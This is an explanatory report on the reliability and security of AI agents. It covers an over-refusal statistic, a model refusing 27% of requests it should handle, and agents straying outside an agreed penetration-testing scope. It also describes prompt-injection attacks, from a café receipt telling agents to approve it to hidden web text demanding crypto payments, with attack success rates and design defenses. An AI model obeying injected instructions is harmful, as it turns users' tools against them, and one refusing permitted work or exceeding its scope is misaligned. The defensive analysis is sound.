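A café could print a line at the bottom of its receipts telling AI assistants to approve the receipt without checking it. When the receipts agent opens a receipt file, the harness adds the contents to the prompt, which already contains the user's request. The model receives both as one text and has to work out which parts are instructions from its user. If it mistakes the café's line for one of those instructions, it approves the receipt, even though every tool has worked as designed.

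The trick does little harm if the agent can only edit a spreadsheet. If the agent also has an email tool, a similar line could make it send the user's files to a stranger. An instruction in any source could misuse any tool, so

routes for an attack = sources the agent reads × harmful actions it can take.

An agent that reads one folder and edits one spreadsheet gives an attacker one route, from the folder to the spreadsheet. If its developer adds three more sources (the user's inbox, shared calendars and the web) and three more actions (sending email, making payments and deleting files), there are 4 × 4 = 16 routes. Browser agents are especially exposed because anyone can publish a web page. Anthropic points out that attackers could also exploit these agents' ability to fill in forms, click buttons and download files. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino,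 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found real websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

### Why a low average failure rate gives little comfort

In ordinary use, a rare fault rarely does damage. But an attacker repeats whichever input works best, so the relevant figure is the highest failure rate on any input the attacker can find, rather than the average.

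Suppose an agent ignores all but one of 10,000 possible wordings of an injected instruction. Its average failure rate across those wordings is 0.01%. A tester who tries 300 of them at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failures and can then correctly conclude, by the rule of three, that the average is below about 1%. But an attacker who finds the one wording that works will succeed every time.

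Attackers can also try repeatedly. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that a single strong attack on the model, released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, these rates would have been 38% and 99%, so some targets probably resisted nearly every attack. Even so, the single-attempt rate greatly understates how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

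Anthropic notes that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing any particular victim. If an email reached a million agents and 0.1% of them followed its instructions, the attacker would control 1,000 agents.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

A fixed list of known attacks is therefore a poor test of a defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. Most of the studies that introduced these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

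The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack to suit each defense. In the automated versions, a program tried an attack on the defended model and used the response to improve its next attempt. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Two of the defenses relied on careful prompt wording. One marked the text that the model should trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the outside material. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Neither figure predicts how often attackers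 will hijack ordinary users' agents, and the 1% depended on which attacks were in the fixed set.

Repeated attempts also make attacks on newer commercial models more likely to succeed. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from tests that the security firm Gray Swan had run on its models. On a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, Claude Fable 5.1 followed the injected instruction in 0.1% of single attempts. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time.

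Gray Swan also used an automated attacker that had been trained against earlier Claude models in the same 40 coding scenarios as the test. It made 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 per model. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The last row of the table adds Anthropic's "probes", which inspect the results of tool calls and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

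| Attempts that succeeded | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 9.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Stronger attacker | 56.9% | 90.9% | 19.5% |
| Stronger attacker, with probes | 12.8% | 18.2% | 15.8% |

The first two rows use the same models and scenarios and differ only in the strength of the attacker. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker and much less safe against the stronger one, so the first test was unreliable even for choosing between the two models. The probes helped a great deal, but the stronger attacker still succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

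Fable 5.1's own safeguards seem to have caused most of its vulnerability to attack. When its hacking filter blocks a request, Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger attacker's test without probes, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though these may have contained weaker attacks because the filter had diverted the others. Still, a test of Fable 5.1 without the filter would probably have missed this vulnerability.

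Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument applies well to a company's private coding agent but less well to a popular household assistant, because an attacker can install a copy and practice on it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a similar case in its design, in which an attacker perfects web pages against one agent and then uses them unchanged against another.

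### A guarantee that covers every attack

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that better models will solve prompt injection. Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions or use a second model to detect them, but both methods only lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Image recognition researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade without solving it. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as both the agents and their defenses depend on current language models.

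The researchers think agents for particular applications can do better if developers make it impossible for untrusted text an agent has read to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to varying degrees. In one, called plan-then-execute, an assistant might handle a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe, as follows.

1. The model reads the user's request, but not yet the calendar.
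2. It writes a plan with two actions, which are to read today's calendar and to send an email to John Doe's address.
3. The harness fixes this list of actions, so the model can no longer change it.
4. The harness reads the calendar, and a model turns the entries into a message.
5. The harness sends the message to the address in the plan.

Now suppose an attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation containing an injected instruction. The model may follow the instruction while writing the message, but it can't add a third action or choose another recipient. These limits hold however the instruction is worded, because ordinary code enforces the plan. The developer can verify that code in the usual way and doesn't have to estimate how often attacks succeed.

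Despite this guarantee, an attacker could still change what the email says, and the design offers no protection if the user pastes malicious text into the request. A stricter design would suit the receipts agent better. A separate model with no tools would read each receipt, and the harness would accept only a number from that model. A malicious receipt could still put a false total in its own row, but a dishonest café could do that anyway by printing a false receipt. The malicious receipt could not affect other rows or cause the agent to send an email.

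Plan-then-execute rules out tasks in which the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. If a user asks an assistant to deal with their inbox, it can't decide whether to reply, pay a bill or book an appointment until it has opened the messages. An agent looking for the cause of a software bug has the same difficulty, because what it reads in each file may determine which file it should change.

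The design restricts an agent's choice of steps more than the range of subjects it can handle. A model can write a new plan for each request, so the same assistant could book a table and reconcile receipts, provided it could plan each job in advance. But many of the tasks people most want to hand over begin with a message or web page the agent has not yet read.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a looser restriction. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

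- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if malicious text reaches the agent, the agent has access to the data, and the agent can send the data out. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, whose developer could remove or limit one of these conditions by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs to read untrusted text, access private data, and send data out at the same time should not work without human approval or another reliable check.

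The receipts agent has all three, because it reads documents from strangers, opens private files and sends email. Under the rule, someone would have to approve the email to the accountant. That is a small burden once a month, but a household assistant that reads and pays bills would need approval throughout the day. Changing the properties partway through a session helps with some jobs. For example, an agent could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opened the user's files. Meta admits that some popular uses will still be hard to fit into the rule, such as background work that approval requests would disrupt.

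The security company Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule limits what agents can do, and that asking for approval shifts the burden to users, "which we know fails". Meta itself says that a user may click through a warning without thinking.

The rule can also give a false sense of security. A diagram of it in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any two of the properties "Safe". But an agent that reads untrusted mail and private files, and can't take any action, could still give its user false bank details for a supplier, and the user might then pay the attacker. In its text, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says that it does not cover misinformation in an agent's replies.

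### Can developers make the risk low enough?

*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed Meta's hard limits and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said prompt injection was fixable. The case that it is fixable is stronger now than it was then. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface, and 57.1% of the time with safeguards on. In a similar test that Anthropic reported in September, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 14 scenarios, with two successes in 2,800 attempts.

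Developers also add safeguards around the model. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. In browser tests with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.6% of the time without these safeguards and never with auto mode. In July, Anthropic had also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to run the headline "Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection".

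These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the problem is solved. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a perfect record would only imply, by the rule of three, that attacks succeed in fewer than about 2.7% of scenarios. A bigger limitation is that the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The record is therefore weak evidence of how well auto mode would resist an attacker who has studied it, and the coding tests show how much difference a better attacker can make.

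According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the security organization OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to keep each agent's tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid login does not establish which actions the agent is authorized to take.

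Requests for confirmation can stop an attack that has fooled the model, if the user reads them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, its user will see an attack about once every 500 days, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. Developers can reduce the number of requests by asking only about serious actions, but they have to decide in advance which actions are serious.

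Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what an attacker could gain. If 10 million agents each read one injected instruction a month and followed 0.1% of them, attackers would hijack 10,000 agents a month. A company could refund that many small purchases, but it could not take back 10,000 sets of leaked medical records. A developer might therefore let an agent pay small bills by itself but have the harness block it from sending files to anyone its user has not approved.

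## Does narrowing an agent make it more reliable?

Developers can narrow an agent by blocking it from sending files to strangers, offering it only for bookkeeping, or making it stop for approval every ten steps. They usually hope that a narrower agent will fail less often and that its remaining failures will be easier to find and limit. There is stronger evidence for the second benefit, which is possible even if the agent still fails often.

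### A narrow agent can still fail often

Customer support at a single online shop is a fairly narrow job. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave agents 150 support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested in December 2025, failed about 40% of them. Newer models would probably do better, but the narrow setting evidently did not make these agents reliable.

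The failures did follow patterns, which Ritchie and colleagues sorted into five classes, from misusing a tool to missing what a customer obviously meant. Three models searched for graphics cards by "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled the name without a space, and reported that the shop did not carry them. The shop's developer could prevent this with a search that ignores spaces, but no simple rule would catch every case where a model misses what a customer meant, even in one shop. GPT-5, for example, did not classify one refund request as a return, although the customer had mentioned that the package had arrived.

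A narrow agent's failures are easier to find because there is less to test. In the earlier calculation, vouching for 50 kinds of job at once took more than 34,000 clean runs, but five would take about 2,300. The tests are useful even if the agent does badly. If the receipts agent fails on 10% of receipts and nearly all of those are handwritten, the developer can send handwritten receipts to a person.

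A narrower agent may also have a higher success rate just because it no longer attempts the hard tasks. If the developer of the earlier office-and-travel agent dropped travel, its success rate would rise from 81.6% to 99%, but it wouldn't do any of its remaining tasks better. To find out whether narrowing improves an agent's work, a tester has to compare the narrow and general versions on the same tasks.

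### Six ways to narrow an agent

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can give a very capable model little freedom. Each common limit on an agent's freedom removes a different source of uncertainty.

| What the developer limits | What becomes more certain | What can still go wrong |
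|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which kinds of request to test | Unusual requests of those kinds |
| Tools | Which actions are possible | Poor use of the remaining tools |
| Permissions | What a mistake or an attack can damage | Mistakes within the permitted area |
| Steps | How long errors can build up before someone looks | The person may miss them |
| Order of work (a fixed workflow) | What happens next | Bad work within a step |
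| Actions without approval | Which actions need a person's consent | The person may approve without reading |

Instructions alone are a weak way to limit a model to certain tasks. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used written instructions to turn 20 openly available models into 21 kinds of special-purpose assistant. On average, the models refused 88% of plainly off-topic questions but only 29% of those that a program had reworded to look relevant. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the reworded questions, but it also refused 27% of the requests it was supposed to handle. Reminding a model of its instructions helped considerably, and newer models may follow them better. A developer who relies on instructions still has to test whether the agent stays within its limits, as well as how it performs inside them.

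An assistant without a payment tool can't pay anyone, however the user words the request. Removing tools also leaves fewer irrelevant ones to distract the assistant. Such distraction lowered the scores of all ten models that Li and colleagues tested.

Permissions let an agent keep a tool but use it only under certain conditions. An airline's agent may need to cancel tickets, for example, but never for a flight that has already flown. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 such rules for agents that handled customer service, a car's voice controls and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple checks.

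Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the rules they studied. The other 33 rules, such as not making up information, required judgment. A language model wrote the medical rules, so the 74% is only a rough guide to what real businesses could enforce. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Checks in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The researchers suggest this is because a blocked agent gets a clear error message and can try something else.

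A better model also breaks fewer rules. On the customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. But a lower average rate is not enough for a hospital that cannot tolerate even one leaked patient database, because it needs to make the leak impossible.

These rules are easier to write for an agent with a fixed purpose. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security, 25 for agents with a fixed purpose and 55 for general-purpose agents. Only five had checkable rules that applied across an agent's tasks, and all five were for fixed-purpose agents. A general-purpose agent can have a few universal rules, such as never emailing files to an unapproved address. But a rule that refunds over $50 need approval makes sense only once the developer knows the agent will work for a shop.

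Limiting how many steps an agent takes at a time gives a person a chance to stop errors from building up. The earlier agent that got 99% of its steps right completed only 60.5% of its 50-step jobs. If a person checked its work every ten steps and repaired four in five of the stretches that contained an error, it would complete about 91% of those jobs correctly. A fixed workflow goes further and sets the order of the steps in advance, as in the plan-then-execute design for resisting attacks.

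### How well do people check an agent's actions?

How well human approval works depends on how closely the person pays attention. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. A person approves each important action beforehand, reviews the results afterward, or steps in only when the harness detects a risk, such as an irreversible action.

Asking people to approve an agent's commands before they run worked poorly in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one that would not run. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

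Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic filter, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the filter let through, so adding their judgment would have helped very little. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and people may be more careful with their own files than with a test project. However, Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests in ordinary work. They reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so a person may be more useful reviewing a plan than approving each command.

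### What developers chose in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* provides the most detailed evidence on how developers limit their agents. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and analyzed the 86 responses about systems in use or in a pilot. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems.

In the survey, 68% of the deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used structured workflows. The insurance agent mentioned earlier, for instance, always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model determines how to do each part but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

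Other teams limited what their agents could damage. One agent investigates faults in live software but can only read data and write a report for an engineer. Another has the same access rights as the employee who uses it.

These limits partly made up for a lack of testing. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on users' feedback, monitoring and trials that compared different versions. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

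The study shows what teams chose but not how their choices affected failure rates. It covered only agents that had reached users and had no comparison group of similar agents with looser limits. Teams also kept runs short for reasons besides reliability, including speed. Even such a comparison could mislead, because developers may put the tightest limits on agents that do the hardest jobs. Tightly limited agents might then fail more often even if the limits helped.

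The sample was not random either. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so even in a random sample the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers collected their data from April to November 2025 and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole field.

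*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of 138 conference talks, reports that teams similarly used fixed workflows for predictable tasks and increasingly introduced agents in stages. They started with simple tasks and allowed more autonomy as they gathered test results and feedback.

### Have the limits loosened since?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, a coding agent, worked in each turn before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change was mostly in the most ambitious uses. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced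 users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many had moved from approving each action to watching for trouble.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. This average is not comparable to Pan and colleagues' ten-step figure, because it covers prompts to a single coding product, while theirs describes the limits on many products in different industries.

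The clearest change came in August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users now approve each action only if they choose to. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. The filter still blocks some actions, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

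People remain involved in other kinds of work. *Beyond Automation* (2026) surveyed penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Of the 159 who used language models, 86.8% still had to intervene at least some of the time. Even among the 60 who mainly set a goal and let the model plan the work, 46 had to intervene. In large companies, people verify 69% of agents' decisions, according to a Dynatrace survey cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026).

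None of these sources repeats Pan and colleagues' questions with a similar group, so it is unknown how far the 68% has moved. They do suggest that approval of every action is declining faster than human review in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar shift, advising developers to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. It considers approval of every action impossible in long jobs.

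### A general agent against a specialized one

An experiment can show whether a specialized agent does the same tasks better than a general one, which surveys cannot. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent with one built for ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The general agent used the same code and prompts for these games as for mazes and command-line tasks. Both agents ran in Codex with the same models.

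The specialized agent's software sorted the agent's observations by level and attempt, required it to keep a written description of how the game worked, and restarted the level whenever it lost. The general agent had the information and tools to do all this, but had to decide to do it. The specialized agent received no extra rules or solutions.

The general agent's instructions already told it to restart after losing. Rodionov then made one change, having a script do the restarting instead. The table shows average scores across 25 games. An agent scores higher by completing more levels and using fewer actions.

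| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With scripted restart | Specialized agent | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 34% |

The specialized agent performed better with both models at every setting, and the scripted restart closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap. A developer can evidently improve an agent just by scripting a routine decision instead of leaving it to the agent.

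Some of the improvement may have come from extra computation. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the scripted restart tripled the general agent's token use, weighted by cost, and the specialized agent used 4.5 times as much as the general one. Rodionov could not separate the effect of better procedures from that of more computation. The improvement may also have caused some of the extra token use, because an agent that reaches more levels plays more of the game. But with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the scripted restart added 2.3 points while using only 5% more tokens, so extra computation is a less likely explanation there.

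This is good evidence that specialization can raise an average score on the same tasks. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because Rodionov did not report how often each agent repeated its successes on the same game. The result may not carry over to household errands, and the earlier comparisons of specialized and general harnesses were mixed.

### How self-driving cars limit their conditions

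Makers of self-driving cars faced a similar problem, because nobody can test a car on every road in every kind of weather. They state an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. Claytex's *Understanding Operational Design Domain to create Informed Safety in Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* quotes the definition from the engineering body SAE, which covers environment, location, time of day and road features. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* lists what a description can include under an international standard, such as approved roads, speeds and amounts of rain or snow.

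The domain specifies the environment E that the definition of reliability requires. A maker can test the system in those conditions and claim a failure rate for them without claiming anything about conditions outside the domain, such as a blizzard. Users also need to know the limits. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the standards organization ASAM, argues that telling users what the system can and cannot do helps prevent misuse.

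International regulation now includes this approach. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its domain. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that also covers monitoring vehicles after they go into use. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* applies the same idea to trains, logistics and mobile robots.

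A domain for the receipts agent might look like this.

| Condition | A self-driving car | The receipts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Approved streets in one city | One folder and one spreadsheet |
| What it can handle | Daylight and light rain | Printed receipts in US or Canadian dollars |
| How much it can do | Up to 40 miles an hour | Up to 200 receipts a run |
| Which actions it takes | Driving and parking | Flagging rows and drafting an email |
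| What it does at the limit | Stops somewhere safe | Saves its work, changes nothing more and asks the user |

*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes similar specifications for agents with a fixed purpose. Each one describes the knowledge an agent works from, the systems it acts on, and how someone verifies and approves its work.

The last row of the table matters because test results from inside the domain don't show how the agent will behave outside it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) states that, for agents based on language models, leaving the domain voids every guarantee and triggers a planned fallback, such as handing control to a person. Stopping isn't a safe fallback for some jobs. For example, an agent that stops between canceling one flight and booking another leaves its user without a ticket.

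The agent also has to notice when it reaches the limit of its domain. Ordinary code can count receipts and block access to other folders, but recognizing a handwritten receipt requires a model, which sometimes makes mistakes. If 5% of receipts fall outside the domain and the model misses a tenth of those, the agent will process 0.5% of all receipts in conditions that nobody tested. A developer who has shown a failure rate below 1% inside the domain therefore has to allow for failures on up to another 0.5% of receipts.

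*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that telling agents to quit when appropriate made them substantially safer, with little loss in completed work. Testers also need to measure whether agents stay within their limits separately from whether they succeed. *ScopeBench* (2026) does this for penetration testing, where attacking a computer outside the agreed scope may be a crime. Its grader checks the complete record of each run because an agent can go out of scope and still fail its task.

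### The case for a general agent

The main cost of narrowing is the work that the agent no longer does. Suppose a narrow agent handles 60% of a user's requests and succeeds on 99% of those, while a general agent attempts everything and succeeds 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, the narrow agent completes 594 and fails 6, and the general agent completes 900 and fails 100. If each success is worth $1, each failure costs $c and a declined request is worth nothing, the general agent is the better choice when

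900 − 100c > 594 − 6c.

This holds if c is less than about 3.3. The general agent is therefore better for suggesting restaurants, where a bad suggestion does little harm, and the narrow one is better for paying invoices. In either case, the narrow agent's higher success rate is not enough to decide which agent is better.

Some jobs are also hard to narrow because nobody can list what they will involve. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds agents particularly well suited to such work, since a model can interpret an unexpected situation and devise a response, but recommends using them only where people can supervise and override them. A fixed workflow would be easier to test, but it would have no step for cases its developer did not foresee.

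Users may also remove limits that get in their way. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, according to Anthropic. A sandbox avoids constant requests, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. If a strict limit leads users to turn off all protection, a looser limit that they keep may be safer.

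A developer could instead cover many kinds of request with a team of narrow agents, but they have to pass work to one another. Imagine that one agent books a trip, another updates the calendar and a third files the expenses. If each succeeds 99% of the time and each of the two hand-offs preserves the necessary details 97% of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.99³ × 0.97² = 91%.

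One agent that did the whole job correctly 95% of the time would be better than a group of specialists that together succeeded less often, even if each specialist did its own part better. Narrow agents could also each pass their own tests and still fail when working together. Su and colleagues report that practitioners start with as few agents as possible and add others only when doing so measurably improves performance, partly to avoid coordination failures.

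Stronger models may also make custom structure less useful, though this depends on how the benefit is measured. In Rodionov's experiment, the specialized agent's lead fell from 18 points with the weakest setting to 7 with the strongest. But specialization reduced the number of points lost by 28% with the weakest setting (from 65 to 47) and by 76% with the strongest (from 9 to 2). Someone who cares about rare failures therefore still has good reason to choose the specialized agent.

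Custom structure can also cause problems when the model changes. Pan and colleagues found that new models could break workflows built around an older model's behavior, and one team had to keep old models running alongside new ones. A developer can check whether a piece of structure still helps by running the same tasks with and without it, as Rodionov did with the scripted restart. That comparison is less useful for limits meant to prevent damage. A rule that stops an agent from emptying a bank account is worth keeping even if the agent scores the same without it.

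## How can an agent with no fixed purpose be approved for use?

Before a company can sell a medical device, it usually has to state what the device is for, and regulators judge the evidence against that statement. The developer of a generalist agent has no such statement, but can still limit what the agent can access, release it gradually, monitor it in use and repair the damage when it fails. Accidents in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well these measures make up for the missing evidence.

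### Approval for an intended purpose

In the US, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device usually has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale with the same intended use. The intended use determines which evidence counts. For example, to test a program that finds strokes on brain scans, researchers collect scans with and without strokes and count the program's misses and false alarms.

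A hospital assistant that reads scans, answers doctors' questions and drafts letters to patients can't be approved for a single fixed purpose. Moor and colleagues, who introduced the term "generalist medical AI" in Nature in 2023, expected such systems to be unusually hard to validate because doctors could give them tasks that nobody had set before. They wanted doctors to know which uses were approved, and the software to warn anyone who went beyond them. To do that, the software would have to detect when a use was untested.

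The European Union's AI Act also ties its requirements to a system's purpose. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) has to test it against thresholds that suit its intended purpose. The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

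The Act recognizes general-purpose systems but has no separate approval process for them. Developers of general-purpose models must document their testing, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties mainly concern the model, not a finished agent with its tools and permissions.

An agent's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Reconciling receipts, for example, is not on the high-risk list. If an employer starts using an agent built to reconcile receipts to rank job applicants, the employer has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including testing. If the developer had advertised the agent for recruitment, the developer would have those duties. Whoever chose the use is therefore responsible for testing, but this requires an office manager who types one new request to realize that the company may have become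 a provider.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Stand-alone systems were due to meet them from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for those built into other products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules won't require anyone to test an agent before using it to rank applicants. The amendments also expanded the EU AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

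### Substitutes for a complete test

A developer or a company that wants to use an agent has several partial substitutes for testing every possible task.

| Measure | What it helps with | What it misses or catches too late |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one use at a time | Poor work on the approved task | Uses that nobody declared |
| Minimum reliability scores | Agents that often fail the test tasks | Rare failures and unfamiliar requests |
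| A safety case | Safety claims with no evidence behind them | Dangers its writers did not think of |
| Staged release | Common failures that early users notice | Rare failures, and those that take months to appear |
| Monitoring | Known warning signs | Damage that takes only seconds |
| Undoing actions | Reversible mistakes that someone notices in time | Leaked files and sent emails |
| Incident reporting | Faults that other people have already met | The first accident of each kind |

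Approving an agent for one use at a time gives it a fixed purpose to be tested against. An accounting firm could try the receipts agent on 300 of the firm's past jobs and, if the results were good, approve it for receipts only. The evidence would be directly relevant to that use, but it wouldn't show how well the agent drafts a tax return, which an employee might also ask it to do.

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to real work. They would require more of an agent that acts without review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they argue, but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. The reason is simple arithmetic:

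share of jobs with an uncaught mistake = failure rate × share of mistakes the reviewer misses.

If an agent fails 10% of its jobs and a reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, 1% of jobs go wrong. To match that without a reviewer, the agent would have to fail no more than 1% of the time. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 300 test runs without a failure, compared with 30 for a 10% failure rate. But if the reviewer caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, 8.6% of jobs would still go wrong. A company therefore shouldn't accept a less reliable agent merely because a person has to approve its actions.

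Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could tune agents to raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults. A good score could then become an excuse to release an agent too early.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. The developer of the receipts agent might claim that it cannot permanently destroy a user's records, and support the claim in three steps.

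1. The agent's login can read the receipts folder but cannot delete anything in it. As evidence, a tester tries to delete a file with that login and fails.
2. The harness copies the spreadsheet to separate storage before each run. As evidence, someone restores last month's copy.
3. The agent cannot reach any other login. As evidence, someone searches its environment for stored passwords and access keys.

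None of these steps depends on what the user asks for, so the argument also works for a generalist agent. But a claim that the agent does every job well would need evidence about jobs that nobody has described. A safety case for a generalist agent is therefore most convincing about what the agent cannot do.

In a staged release, the developer offers the agent to a small group first. Suppose 1,000 people each give it one job a day for a week, making 7,000 runs. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs is almost certain to appear, probably about seven times. If users notice and report only one failure in ten, however, the developer has just an even chance of hearing about it. A fault that occurs once in a million runs has a 0.7% chance of appearing that week, even though it could happen every day after a full release.

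Monitoring continues after the release, and its value depends on how soon someone acts on the warning:

failures before the fix = jobs per day × failure rate × days until the fix.

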